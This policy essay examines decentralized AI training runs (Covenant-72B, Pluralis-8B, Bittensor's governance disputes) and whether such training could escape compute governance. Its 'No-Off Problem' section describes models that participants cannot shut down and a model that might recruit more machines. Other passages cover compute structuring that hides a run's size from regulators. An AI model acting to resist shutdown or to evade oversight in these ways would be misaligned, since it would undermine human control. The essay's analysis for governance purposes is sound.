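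Clark imagines a future in which many of the models on people's own devices come from distributed training, while proprietary models run in the cloud. Distributed runs have already used enough compute to train such device models. The 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP used to train Covenant-72B could train an 8-billion-parameter model on about 10 trillion tokens. None of the joint runs has used much more than a tenth of that much text. Small models seem to lose more quality when peers exchange updates rarely, but their updates are also smaller, so peers could exchange them more often.

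## Find out who can join, change or stop a run

To check whether a run is permissionless or censorship-resistant, it helps to ask who may join, who scores the work, who pays, what route the data takes, who holds the weights and who can halt the run.

The last row of the table is mostly inference from how the systems work, because nobody appears to have tried to shut down any of these runs.

| Question | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B | Teutonic-I | Consilience (Psyche) |
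|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may join? | Anyone with a suitable machine | Anyone whose machine passes Pluralis's checks | Anyone with a model to submit | Approved participants |
| Who scores the work? | A validator | No validator; Pluralis monitors the machines | A program that runs the duels | Unconfirmed |
| Who pays participants? | Bittensor, in new TAO | Unconfirmed | Bittensor, in new TAO | Unconfirmed |
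| Where does the data pass? | Through Cloudflare's storage service | Between participants' machines and Pluralis's | Contestants share finished checkpoints | Unconfirmed |
| Who holds the weights? | Every peer and the public | Pluralis; each contributor node has one stage | Contestants and the public | Every peer and the public |
| Who can halt the run? | Whoever runs the validator; Bittensor's key holders; Cloudflare, at least for a while | Pluralis | The organizers; Bittensor's key holders | Probably Nous Research |

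The description of Consilience as whitelisted comes from Lidin and colleagues, most of whom work for a competitor of Nous Research.

### How Covenant-72B selected its contributors

Anyone could register for Covenant-72B without approval. Each Bittensor subnet has room for 192 miners and 64 validators, according to Crypto Valley Journal. The hardware was a much greater obstacle to joining, because each peer was expected to have eight B200 GPUs. The run never came close to filling the subnet. At least 70 participants took part overall, but on average only 24.4 were active and 16.9 were contributing at a time.

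Joining didn't guarantee that a peer's work would enter the model, because a validator chose which packets to use. Lidin and colleagues describe this process:

1. Each peer uploads its compressed pseudo-gradient to its own storage space at Cloudflare, an American internet company, and gives the others access.
2. The validator quickly checks every peer, for example to see whether its copy of the model still matches the shared one.
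3. For some of the peers, the validator measures the loss on a little text before and after applying the packet. It does this with text assigned to that peer and with other text.
4. If the packet helps more with the other text, the peer gets a negative score, since it may have copied someone else's work.
5. The validator combines these results with a ranking from earlier rounds and selects the best packets.
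6. The system rescales the packets so that none is much larger than the median.

The last step, rescaling, limits sabotage. If 16 peers submitted packets of normal size and another submitted one 50 times as large, the large packet would make up about three-quarters of the total without rescaling and about a seventeenth with it.

This is a good way to run an open network because work is judged regardless of who did it, but it gives a lot of power to whoever writes the validator's rules. The developers also made decisions about the training itself. When fewer peers took part than planned, they held the learning rate steady for 13,500 steps to lengthen the run. Later, when the loss stopped improving, they reduced the size of the shared updates by 35%. Lidin and colleagues mention no vote among participants on either change.

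Cloudflare could also have interrupted the run, because every packet passed through its storage service. Lidin and colleagues chose this setup because uploads are fast, peers don't have to connect to each other directly, and the validator can inspect packets without putting them on the blockchain. If Cloudflare had closed the accounts, training would have stopped, but probably only until the developers moved to another storage company.

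### Pluralis's gatekeeper

Pluralis-8B was also open to strangers, but every machine had to go through a program called the Authorizer. Avraham and colleagues describe it as "a single admission and trust authority". It can check four things:

- whether the machine has enough memory and a fast enough connection;
- whether it runs an unmodified copy of Pluralis's software;
- whether the other machines can reach it;
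- which account it belongs to, so that Pluralis can ban someone who misbehaves.

The Authorizer gives each accepted machine a signed digital credential. Machines check each other's credentials directly, so they don't have to contact the Authorizer every time they exchange data. The credentials expire quickly, and Pluralis can remove a machine by not renewing its credential. During a run, Pluralis staff can also change the hardware requirements, the joining rate and the maximum number of participants.

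Avraham and colleagues give sensible reasons for all this. A slow machine can hold up its whole stage, and altered software could corrupt the model. Many machines joining at once could disrupt the shared directory that machines use to find each other. The Authorizer also assigns each newcomer to a stage, because contributors who chose their own might crowd into some stages and leave others short of machines.

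The connection requirements exclude some people regardless of their hardware. Pluralis required signals to reach its machines and return within 80 milliseconds. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a contributor could be at most 8,000 kilometers away, and less in practice because cables don't run in straight lines.

Pluralis could also have stopped the run by switching off its own 24 machines in the first and last stages, because no text could pass through the model without them. Avraham and colleagues say that the run "was not decentralized", although they want to build a system that works without central coordination.

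Pluralis would find it hard to copy Covenant AI's solution. A validator like Covenant-72B's needs the whole model to test whether a contribution lowers the loss, but Pluralis doesn't want any participant to have the whole model. This may be partly why Pluralis relies so much on checking machines before they join.

### Covenant AI leaves Bittensor

On 9 April 2026, a month after Covenant AI published Covenant-72B, the company's founder, Sam Dare, announced on X that it was leaving Bittensor. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Dare wrote that the network's central promise, that no single entity controls it, "is a lie". He also said that Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves effectively controlled the three-person group in charge of network upgrades and made changes whenever he liked.

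Dare also accused Steeves of four specific actions against Covenant AI:

- suspending emissions to its subnets;
- taking away its ability to moderate its own community channels;
- declaring its infrastructure obsolete without consulting it;
- selling large amounts of its subnet tokens during disputes to put pressure on the company.

Steeves replied the next day. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) quotes him as writing, "I do not have the ability to suspend emissions." He said he had sold some of his tokens in Covenant AI's three subnets because the subnets weren't running and were destroying nearly all the rewards meant for miners. He also said the sales affected emissions in the same way as anyone else's would and came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams.

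Steeves acknowledged temporarily stopping Dare from deleting posts in a channel. He said that the posts contained genuine criticism, that Dare had remained a moderator, and that he had later restored Dare's ability to delete posts. He said he didn't know what the accusation about infrastructure meant. He didn't respond to the claim that he controlled the group in charge of upgrades.

The two accounts of the emissions may be compatible. Emissions follow recent net deposits, so a large investor can reduce a subnet's funding by selling its tokens, without special powers. Steeves admits selling. Dare may have been calling the effect of those sales a suspension, or he may have meant that someone intervened directly.

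The blockchain's public records should help settle this, since they include token sales and privileged transactions. An analyst could look for transactions that changed the three subnets' emissions in the weeks before 9 April, and compare Steeves's sales with the size of each subnet's pool. When Covenant AI left, BTC-ECHO noted that nobody had independently confirmed the accusations. No confirmation appears to have come out since.

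Dare's conduct damaged his credibility with many Bittensor investors. According to TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism*, he sold subnet tokens for about 37,000 TAO, or roughly $10 million, within hours of his announcement. That was about as much as the network issues in ten days. The price of TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours and later to about $262, a total drop of 22%.

TAO Daily also quotes Fish, the owner of another subnet, who said that Steeves had built the first version of Templar, given Dare the owner key for free and supported him financially. Fish said Steeves had sold about 5% of his holdings, while Steeves claimed to have sold less than 1% of his investment. Both figures could be right, because a holding can be worth much more or less than the amount invested in it. Whether Dare was right about who controls the network doesn't depend on his profits or on Steeves's help.

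### The three keys

Bittensor's own documents support much of Dare's complaint about the network's structure. Bittensor's *Governance* explains that the Triumvirate holds "sudo", the power to carry out privileged operations such as replacing the blockchain's software. The Triumvirate is a shared account with three keys, all belonging to the Opentensor Foundation, which created Bittensor. There was no voting on the blockchain as of mid-2026.

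Bittensor's *Governance* (2024) describes the Triumvirate as foundation employees whose proposals formally need approval from more than half of a Senate of leading validators. Bittensor has since removed the Senate's voting system from its software and has not yet launched a replacement.

Crypto Valley Journal reports that the foundation also controls the blockchain's proof-of-authority system, in which only approved machines can add new blocks of transactions. In a roadmap, Bittensor calls the project "operationally centralized" and lists blockchain validation among the powers the foundation still has to hand over. Bittensor says the foundation kept this control to protect the project and make sure it worked.

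That is a reasonable way to manage a young network, but it contradicts some of the project's public promises. *The Bittensor Delegates Charter*, from the Opentensor Foundation, says that openness and decentralization are "immutably written into its code", but the Triumvirate can replace that code.

These documents don't prove that Steeves controls the Triumvirate or that anyone used its powers against Covenant AI. Whoever can replace the blockchain's software can also change how it distributes emissions, though Steeves may be right that he can't personally suspend them.

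Bittensor plans to require two rounds of approval for privileged operations. According to Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026), about 20 selected people could make proposals, and two of the three Triumvirate members would have to approve each one. Up to 32 subnet owners and major validators would then have one to two days to object. If all 32 seats were filled, a proposal would take effect automatically unless 17 members voted against it.

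This would be an improvement because outsiders could block a change for the first time since the Senate lost its vote. But the Triumvirate would keep its veto. New Triumvirate members would also have to go through the same procedure, so existing members would have a say in choosing their successors. Bittensor had not launched the system as of June 2026.

### What happened to subnet 3

Subnet 3 and its source of funding continued after the loss of their operator, but Covenant AI's training program ended. According to TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live*, Steeves rebuilt the subnet from scratch as Teutonic.

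After leaving the project, Dare at first still held the owner key, which gave him a claim to the owner's 18% of emissions. How the two sides resolved this is unconfirmed.

Steeves also proposed a rule under which subnet owners would lock up their tokens, so that investors could see well in advance if an owner was preparing to sell. Investors could also use their own locked tokens to support a different team. Bittensor calls this support "conviction". TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* says that a takeover becomes possible at 10% conviction in subnets more than a year old.

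Taking over an average subnet might require locking up only about $1.1 million worth of its tokens, if 10% conviction means a tenth of them. Maymin puts the combined value of all subnet tokens at about $1.4 billion in March 2026, an average of $11 million per subnet. A takeover would let investors replace an operator who had abandoned a run, but it would also let a wealthy outsider take control of a run.

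Victor reports that the conviction upgrade has reached the main network. But according to TAO Daily's account of the roadmap, takeovers only become possible after another sudo transaction. The people who hold the three keys therefore decide when token holders can start replacing subnet owners.

The departure also exposed a weakness in funding runs with emissions. FalconX's *State of Bittensor* describes a concern that start-ups could use emissions to develop their products and then leave the network. (FalconX, a crypto firm, discloses that its strategist Martin Gaspar, who owns a Bittensor data site, would benefit from greater interest in Bittensor.) Covenant AI took its team and research with it when it left, but it had already released its model publicly.

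### The argument from Anthropic's suspension

In June 2026, Anthropic suspended models after a US order. Investors in decentralized AI treated this as an argument for their networks, which supposedly have no company that a government could order to stop. Many of them had a lot of money at stake. According to Crypto Valley Journal, Polychain Capital had invested more than $200 million in Bittensor, and the asset managers Grayscale and Bitwise had applied to list TAO funds on the stock market.

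The argument is partly right. Anthropic can cut off its customers' access because they use its models through servers that the company controls. Covenant AI can't do this with Covenant-72B because it published the weights under the Apache license, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them. A court could order a website to delete the files, but it couldn't recall copies that people had already downloaded.

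But this protection comes from publishing the weights, however the model was trained. Meta trained LLaMA-2-70B in data centers and published the weights, and nobody can recall those either. The investors' argument also depends on a decentralized model that could replace the suspended ones, and no decentralized model is close to the frontier.

Decentralization could affect whether a government can stop a run before it finishes. To interrupt Covenant-72B's training, a government could have approached Covenant AI, Cloudflare, the holders of Bittensor's three keys or the companies that rented out the chips, though some of these might have been outside its jurisdiction. Stopping Pluralis alone would have been enough to end Pluralis-8B's training.

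The best evidence for the investors' view is that subnet 3 had a new operator within days. Covenant AI also published checkpoints from different stages of training, so another team could have continued from one of them if the run had stopped early. This is an advantage over a private company's unfinished model, which outsiders can't continue training.

This episode is still weak evidence that the network could resist a government. Covenant AI left voluntarily after finishing its model. Steeves, a co-founder of the network, took over but started a different type of project instead of continuing Covenant AI's work. A government could have ordered him not to take over, and could have threatened the miners or the exchanges where they sell their TAO. None of these projects appears to have kept a joint training run going after a court, government or cloud company tried to stop it.

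### Models that nobody can copy

Pluralis wants to keep the full model away from participants so that the network can sell access to it. Splitting the model into stages isn't enough, because an attacker could save one stage, then keep rejoining under new names until they had saved them all. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes Pluralis's solution, which is to keep changing the weights so that stages saved at different times don't fit together.

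Let $V$ be the last weight matrix in one stage and $U$ the first in the next. Every so often, the first stage generates a random invertible matrix $T$ and sends it to its neighbor. The two stages then change their weights as follows and delete $T$:

$$V \rightarrow VT, \qquad U \rightarrow T^{-1}U$$

The complete model works exactly as before, because $T$ and its inverse cancel out:

$$(VT)(T^{-1}U) = VU$$

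Suppose $V$ and $U$ are single numbers instead of matrices, with $V = 6$ and $U = 0.5$, so their product is 3. If $T = 2$, they become 12 and 0.25, and the product is still 3. If the next $T$ is 5, they become 60 and 0.05. An attacker who saved 12 from the first change and 0.05 from the second would get a useless product of 0.6. In a real model, the attacker would have to guess a matrix with millions of entries.

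Long and colleagues estimate the chance of collecting a complete, matching set. Let $p$ be the attacker's share of the machines, $R$ the number of copies of each stage, $S$ the number of stages and $T_{\text{steps}}$ the number of periods between changes. Without the changes, the chance is roughly

$$(p\,R\,T_{\text{steps}})^S$$

With them, it falls to roughly

$$(T_{\text{steps}} - 2)(3pR)^S$$

For example, an attacker might have 1% of the machines training a model with 80 stages and 10 copies of each. Without the changes, the first formula reaches 1 after ten periods, so the attacker would soon have every stage. The changes reduce the chance of getting every stage in any one period to about 0.3⁸⁰, or practically zero.

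The protection is much weaker for a model with few stages. Pluralis-8B had seven. If all seven had been open to contributors and the Authorizer had assigned machines at random, an attacker with seven machines would have had a 0.6% chance (7!/7⁷) of getting one in each stage, and could have kept rejoining until that happened. Contributors couldn't have done this in the actual run because Pluralis never gave them the first and last stages.

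One defense, suggested by Long and colleagues, is to restrict each participant to a single stage. This only works if the network can recognize a participant who returns under another name, which requires stronger identity checks. A network may therefore have to be less open to new participants to keep its model private.

Long and colleagues tested the method on two existing models with about half a billion and one billion parameters. After 10,000 changes to the weights, the models predicted text almost exactly as well as before. Changing the weights every 30 seconds added 3% to the time needed to produce an answer and used 10% more graphics memory. The researchers' attempts to repair a model assembled from mismatched stages took at least 60% as much text as training from scratch. That would strongly deter most people, but a rich competitor might still be glad to save up to 40% of the text.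 Nobody appears to have tested the method on a large model in an open network.

The method also doesn't restrict an operator who runs machines in every stage. Avraham and colleagues write of their system that "no single party ever possesses the full weights". This was true of the contributors to Pluralis-8B, but Pluralis had machines in all seven stages and saved checkpoints from them. Its contributors had to trust the company much as customers of a conventional laboratory do.

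Unextractable models conflict with the usual meaning of open AI. Long and colleagues point out that the code and training data can still be public. But people couldn't download the model, run it privately or adapt it without the network's permission, and outside researchers could test it only while they had access. Avraham and colleagues promise "collectively owned models", but owners who fell out with whoever ran the network, as Covenant AI did, couldn't take a copy with them.

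The economic argument for this restriction is serious. Bittensor can pay for models that it gives away only while investors keep buying TAO, and a model that earns money could give contributors a steadier income. But a network that can block people who don't pay can also block people a government wants to exclude.

Unextractable models also lack the protection of published weights, which can't be recalled. If the network shut down, nobody would have a complete copy to run. Losing every machine in a single stage could disable the model. Backups would work only if all the stages had saved their weights in the same period, and anyone who collected them all would have the complete model.

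## Judge whether such training could escape compute governance

Compute governance relies on frontier models needing a huge number of specialized chips. Before a model exists to be tested, the amount of computation planned for its training gives a rough idea of what it will be able to do. A few manufacturers make the chips, and a data center with 100,000 of them needs so much land and electricity that it is hard to hide.

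Governments can use compute to regulate AI in two ways. They can set a legal threshold above which a model's developer takes on certain duties. They can also track chips, for example by controlling exports or by requiring cloud companies to report customers who rent very large numbers of them. The EU and US state laws discussed below set thresholds, while the fear that decentralized training will escape regulation is mostly about tracking.

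### Thresholds in current law

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". *Article 51* (European Commission, text as of 27 July 2026) presumes that a model has such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute because of its capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, and it can change the threshold as technology develops.

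The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose at all. The model should also be able to generate language, images or video and do a wide range of tasks. A model below the threshold may still qualify, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, the guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

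Freshfields also notes that the draft guidelines had set the threshold at 10²² FLOP. Pluralis-8B, INTELLECT-1, Consilience and Covenant-72B would all have exceeded it, but only Consilience and Covenant-72B exceed the final threshold.

Three US states have laws on frontier AI developers. California passed the first in September 2025, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces its text. New York's governor signed an amended law in March 2026 that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says it closely tracks California's. Illinois followed in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the state's law as the first to require annual audits by an independent third party.

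All three laws define a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who trains such a model must publish a short report when releasing it, tell the state about serious safety incidents, and make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it.

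| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Other conditions | Covenant-72B's compute as a share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ | Generates language, images or video; can do many kinds of tasks | 480% |
| EU, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | None, and the Commission can add smaller models | 4.8% |
| California, New York and Illinois, frontier developer | 10²⁶ | None | 0.48% |
| California, New York and Illinois, large frontier developer | 10²⁶ | Annual revenue above $500 million | 0.48% |

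The US federal government has no comparable threshold. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes a federal executive order that set up a voluntary scheme and left the director of the National Security Agency to decide the compute figure.

### What Covenant-72B's developers would have to do

Covenant-72B generates text and was trained with well over 10²³ FLOP, so it is probably a general-purpose model under EU law. According to *EU AI Act*, a compliance guide, developers of such models must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, comply with copyright rules, and publish a summary of the training content.

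The Act exempts open-source models from the first two duties if the developer publishes the weights and describes the model's architecture and use. Covenant AI released its model under the Apache license, so it would probably have to meet only the copyright and summary duties. Even these apply only if Covenant AI supplied the model in the EU as part of a business, and no regulator or court appears to have decided whether it did.

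The state laws would require nothing of Covenant-72B's developers, because training the model used about 1/200 of the compute the laws specify. Their revenue would also be far below the limit. Even if a court counted Bittensor's emissions as revenue, the average subnet would have received about $3.5 million a year at March 2026 prices, and all 128 subnets together about $440 million.

Covenant-72B was too small for the American laws to apply, so it didn't escape regulation. None of these laws bans training a large model. The argument over whether decentralized training could escape regulation concerns larger future runs and stricter rules than those now in force.

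### The argument in four premises

The case that decentralized training could defeat compute governance has four premises:

1. Compute governance depends on training happening in a few large, visible clusters.
2. Permissionless runs use computing power that governments can't easily see.
3. Such runs can produce models with the capabilities that the rules target.
4. Nobody could be ordered to stop such a run.

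All four conditions have to hold for a dangerous model to come out of a run that no government could detect or prevent. If only some hold, the problem is smaller. For example, a government might detect a run but be unable to stop it.

### Does governance depend on large clusters?

Proposals that rely on tracking chips depend on large clusters. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) calls centralized training an attractive target for governance because the clusters are easy to detect and few organizations own them. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, the compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz estimate that only about a dozen companies own data centers that could train a frontier model.

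Legal thresholds depend much less on clusters. The laws apply to whoever trains or supplies a model, however many buildings the chips are in, so a network that used more than 10²⁶ FLOP would have the same basic duties as a company with one huge data center. Large clusters matter for enforcement because developers calculate their own compute, and a government that doubts their figures can check them more easily if it knows where the chips are.

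Export controls take effect when someone sells a chip, before it joins any cluster. Kryś and colleagues expect the controls to remain relevant because the new training methods let developers connect chips differently but don't reduce the number they need.

Epoch AI concludes that decentralized projects limit which models a regulator can affect, to the extent that enforcement relies on training happening in large data centers. If scattered machines can complete a training run of a certain size, inspecting large sites can't reliably control models of that size or smaller. Based on the largest decentralized run finished so far, this limit is about 5 × 10²³ FLOP.

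Decentralized training runs could pass the legal thresholds long before they catch up with the frontier, because the thresholds don't rise automatically as frontier runs grow. If the largest decentralized runs kept growing sixfold a year, as they did between INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, they would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in late 2027 and 10²⁶ in early 2029. If they grew threefold a year, they would pass those levels in late 2028 and at the end of 2030.

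A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP isn't prohibitively expensive either. At Covenant-72B's efficiency and estimated rental price, it would cost about $56 million, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $560 million. Kryś and colleagues estimate that the best-known start-ups in this field had raised about $145 million by mid-2025. If pooled, that would have paid for a single run of roughly 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

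### Are permissionless runs hard to see?

Individual peers are hard to detect or identify. A server with eight chips won't show up in a satellite image, and a blockchain identity doesn't reveal a name or address. An inspector looking for large buildings would have missed any Covenant-72B participant who kept a server in an office.

The runs have been easy to find. Covenant AI, Pluralis and Nous Research all announced theirs before or during training, and Pluralis and Nous had public dashboards. Bittensor recorded participants' registrations and payments on a public blockchain. Outsiders could also estimate the size of Covenant-72B's training run from its published settings.

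California's law requires officials to consider whether people other than the developer can verify that a model meets the definition of a frontier model. An open run does well by that standard because outsiders know far more about its training compute than about that of the closed frontier models of 2026.

The record is biased because outsiders only know about runs that someone announced, so past openness doesn't prove that every future run will be open. But to recruit widely, the organizers of a permissionless run have to tell strangers that it exists, what hardware it requires and how participants will be paid, so they can't keep it secret. The organizers of a secret run would have to choose its participants, which is a different problem from the one these projects pose.

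Buying or renting the hardware also leaves records. Covenant-72B's peers needed data-center chips, and those who rented them had accounts with a cloud company. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time as Covenant-72B's run would take about 3,500 contributing peers with some 28,000 B200s. Heim and Pilz argue in Transformer that governments could track large chip purchases, and that cloud companies already know which customers rent a lot of computing power. Tracking would work less well for thousands of small owners than for the dozen companies they have in mind.

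Consumer graphics cards would be harder to track because millions of people own them for other reasons. Pluralis-8B is the only one of these runs in which such cards did much of the computation, and it used less than a 3,000th of the compute that the state laws specify.

### Can they reach the capabilities that the rules target?

California's law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. Covenant-72B is very unlikely to be capable of any of these, judging by its benchmark scores.

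According to Kryś and colleagues, decentralized start-ups aimed to train models as good as OpenAI's o3 by the end of 2025. The start-ups missed that target, and by then Prime Intellect, the company Kryś and colleagues cite for the goal, had turned to a single cluster to train INTELLECT-3.

Experts have disagreed about what holds decentralized training back. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, told Transformer that training a frontier model on ordinary computers was almost impossible because the internet is too slow and unreliable. Every connection adds a delay, which grows with distance. The largest decentralized model mentioned in the article had 10 billion parameters.

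Epoch AI expects a shortage of computing power, rather than slow connections, to keep decentralized projects behind the frontier this decade, and Covenant-72B's record supports this. This matters for policy because better software could fix slow connections within months, while fixing a chip shortage takes a lot of money.

The best argument for the premise is that the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, as the comparison between Covenant-72B and LLaMA-2-70B showed. If the requirement fell threefold every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 4 × 10²³ FLOP in five years, slightly less than Covenant-72B used. A network that never grew could then train a model as capable as those that today's state laws cover, using 200 times less compute than the legal threshold.

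California's legislature acknowledged in its findings, recorded in AGORA, that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in the future, and that new laws may then be needed. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year.

However, cheaper training helps everyone, and companies with data centers would probably reach any dangerous capability years before decentralized runs did. If one of those companies published its weights, people wouldn't need a decentralized run to get the capability. Open-weight models are reportedly close behind closed ones, so decentralized training currently adds little to this risk. Kryś and colleagues point out that decentralized training would matter more if the companies that now publish weights stopped.

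### The No-Off Problem

*Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) gives the fullest treatment of the fourth premise. It considers models that many paid participants train and run together. Alexander Long, who works at Pluralis Research and supports decentralized training, calls the inability to switch such a model off the most significant long-term risk of his own approach.

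The owner of a data center can stop a model by cutting the power, but a model on a decentralized network keeps working as long as enough participants stay online to hold all its parts. Stopping it would require nearly everyone to leave within a short time. If the model makes money, participants lose income by leaving, and others have a reason to replace them. Long also considers a model that could persuade more people to contribute machines.

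Better protection against sabotage would make a decentralized training run harder to stop. If the network checks only some contributions and fines participants it catches cheating, outsiders could ruin a dangerous run by submitting bad updates, though this would take a lot of money. That emergency measure would fail if the network could check every contribution almost perfectly with little computation. Long suggests that the only option left might then be to disrupt the communication infrastructure itself.

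Every existing run has had an operator whom a government could identify. Long wrote in 2024 that nobody had an effective way to prove that a participant in frontier-scale training had done the work correctly. In place of such a proof, Covenant AI's validator and Pluralis's Authorizer each give one party the power to reject work or machines. A government could order that party to stop, so the projects will remain vulnerable to such an order until they can do without it.

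Laws could also reach the participants. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", and a version of the Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses the same words. The peers in a joint training run might count as such a group, but a court would have to decide whether strangers who follow the same software rules are acting in concert. A state would also struggle to collect fines from anonymous participants abroad.

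Stopping a training run doesn't recall weights that a project has already published. Kryś and colleagues argue that governments would still have some control over the use of those weights, because running a powerful model for many users takes specialized chips that are mostly in data centers.

Networks that run models on scattered machines could weaken that control, but early versions were slow. Long mentions Petals, a volunteer system that produced up to six tokens per second with a 70-billion-parameter model. An agent would need more than four and a half hours to write 100,000 tokens at that speed.

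### Whether open protocols reduce risk

Long nevertheless argues that decentralized training would make AI safer overall. Most of his argument depends on paid networks gathering far more computing power than any company, as he expects them to. If they did, developers would gain more by cooperating than by racing each other, and people in small countries could own part of a leading model and help decide how it behaves.

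His main evidence is Bitcoin, whose miners used an average of about 17 gigawatts in 2022. He compares this with the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024, which would draw about 0.24 gigawatts. Bitcoin's miners therefore used about 70 times as much power as those H100s would.

That comparison is outdated because AI companies are now building single sites of a gigawatt or more, which cuts the ratio to 17 or less. Measured by equipment cost, Bitcoin's network is worth only about one such site, according to Epoch AI. Long also acknowledges that owners of large clusters could join decentralized runs, so the companies he hopes to counterbalance could supply most of a network's power.

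The rest of his case doesn't require enormous scale. He argues that everyone would know the training data and methods, which would make it harder to hide dangerous behavior in a model. This is partly true of Pluralis-8B, whose dataset is public, but not of all open projects. Teutonic's contestants trained in private on data they chose themselves.

Long also argues that if nobody can copy the weights, removing a model's safeguards requires many participants to agree. This is an advantage over publishing the weights, but the participants would earn money from the model's use, so they might not vote for restrictions that drive customers away. Keeping the weights inside the network also makes the No-Off Problem worse, because the people who could shut the model down are the ones who profit from it.

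Clark agrees that the stakes are political, writing that distributed training could move the frontier from a few "compute singletons" to a larger federated group, but only if it catches up. Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralization is good overall, but they list possible benefits, including less concentrated power and training on private data that can stay on its owner's machines. If those benefits are real, restricting decentralized training would sacrifice some of them.

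### One owner with several data centers

The same methods can help a single company train a model across several of its own sites. Kryś and colleagues call this "distributed" training and reserve "decentralised" for runs that use community-supplied machines and have no central coordinator. By that definition, no run in this field has been fully decentralized. The distinction is still useful because the two types of training create different problems for governments.

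Linking data centers is much more likely to produce a frontier model. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* works through a plan for a 10-gigawatt run at 23 sites in the eastern United States, each next to a gas power plant with spare capacity. A 4,800-kilometer fiber network would connect them. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The chips would do about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, roughly 100 times as much as Grok 4's training took.
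2. They would process a batch of text in about five seconds.
3. The sites would then need about 220 milliseconds to combine their gradients, which adds less than 5% to the training time.
4. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

A government could still find these sites. Each would use at least 300 megawatts, and the cables would need permits and construction across several states. One company would own everything and be legally responsible. A rule that applied only to single buildings above a certain size would have to be changed to count all the sites used for one run together, but thresholds based on total training compute already do this.

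The harder case is a developer who rents compute from several cloud companies, so that none of them knows the size of the whole run. Kryś and colleagues call this "compute structuring" and think the new training methods make it more feasible, though they don't know how likely anyone is to try it. Compute structuring doesn't require a permissionless network or a crypto token, so rules aimed at those wouldn't cover it.

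### Post-training of published weights

Post-training a published model takes far less compute than training one from random weights, so compute thresholds are a poor tool for controlling it. Erdil told Transformer that reinforcement learning's effect on governance was very uncertain because researchers didn't yet understand the method as well as ordinary training.

In the EU, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. Few projects come close to that threshold. If Meta trained Llama-3.1-405B on 15 trillion tokens, as it did the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, the training took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. One pass through Nous Research's dataset of 60 billion tokens would add about 1.5 × 10²³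 FLOP, or 0.4% of the original compute.

The state laws are less clear. They count the compute from the original training run and from later changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If this includes another company's original run, a small network that tuned a published model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP would itself become a frontier developer. Otherwise, the network would almost certainly stay below the threshold.

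So far, decentralized post-training has added little to the models it started from. Kryś and colleagues cite a separate benchmarking study in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than its starting model, although they note that flaws common to reinforcement learning research could explain the result. A government worried about decentralized post-training would have to act before a company publishes a model's weights, while the model is still in a data center and the company is easy to identify.

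### Possible responses and their costs

Several proposals would help governments see how rented chips are used. Cloud companies could check the identity of large customers, monitor what type of work the chips are doing, and share this information with each other through a government program. This would help most against compute structuring, but it would expose confidential business information, burden honest customers most, and not cover people who own their chips. Kryś and colleagues say that such work is at an early stage and moving too slowly.

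Governments could also require manufacturers to build monitoring functions into AI chips. These would cover chip owners as well as renters, but only new chips would have them, and the millions already in use would stay in service for years. Owners would also have to trust that nobody could misuse the functions to spy on them or disable their machines.

Kryś and colleagues suggest giving more weight in export controls to memory speed and to the links between chips within a server. Methods such as SparseLoCo greatly reduce traffic between servers, but the eight chips in a Covenant-72B peer still needed fast links to each other. Such controls would be less effective against a network like that of Pluralis, where each machine holds only one part of the model. They would also not restrict chips inside the exporting country, and they would reduce manufacturers' sales.

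Lowering the thresholds would bring decentralized runs under the law, along with many other models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10²³ FLOP by May 2025. Even if the thresholds stay the same, it projects that about 235 notable models will have passed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030, with a range of 61 to 528 across its scenarios. Independent audits for hundreds of developers would be expensive, and some of them would be universities or small companies.

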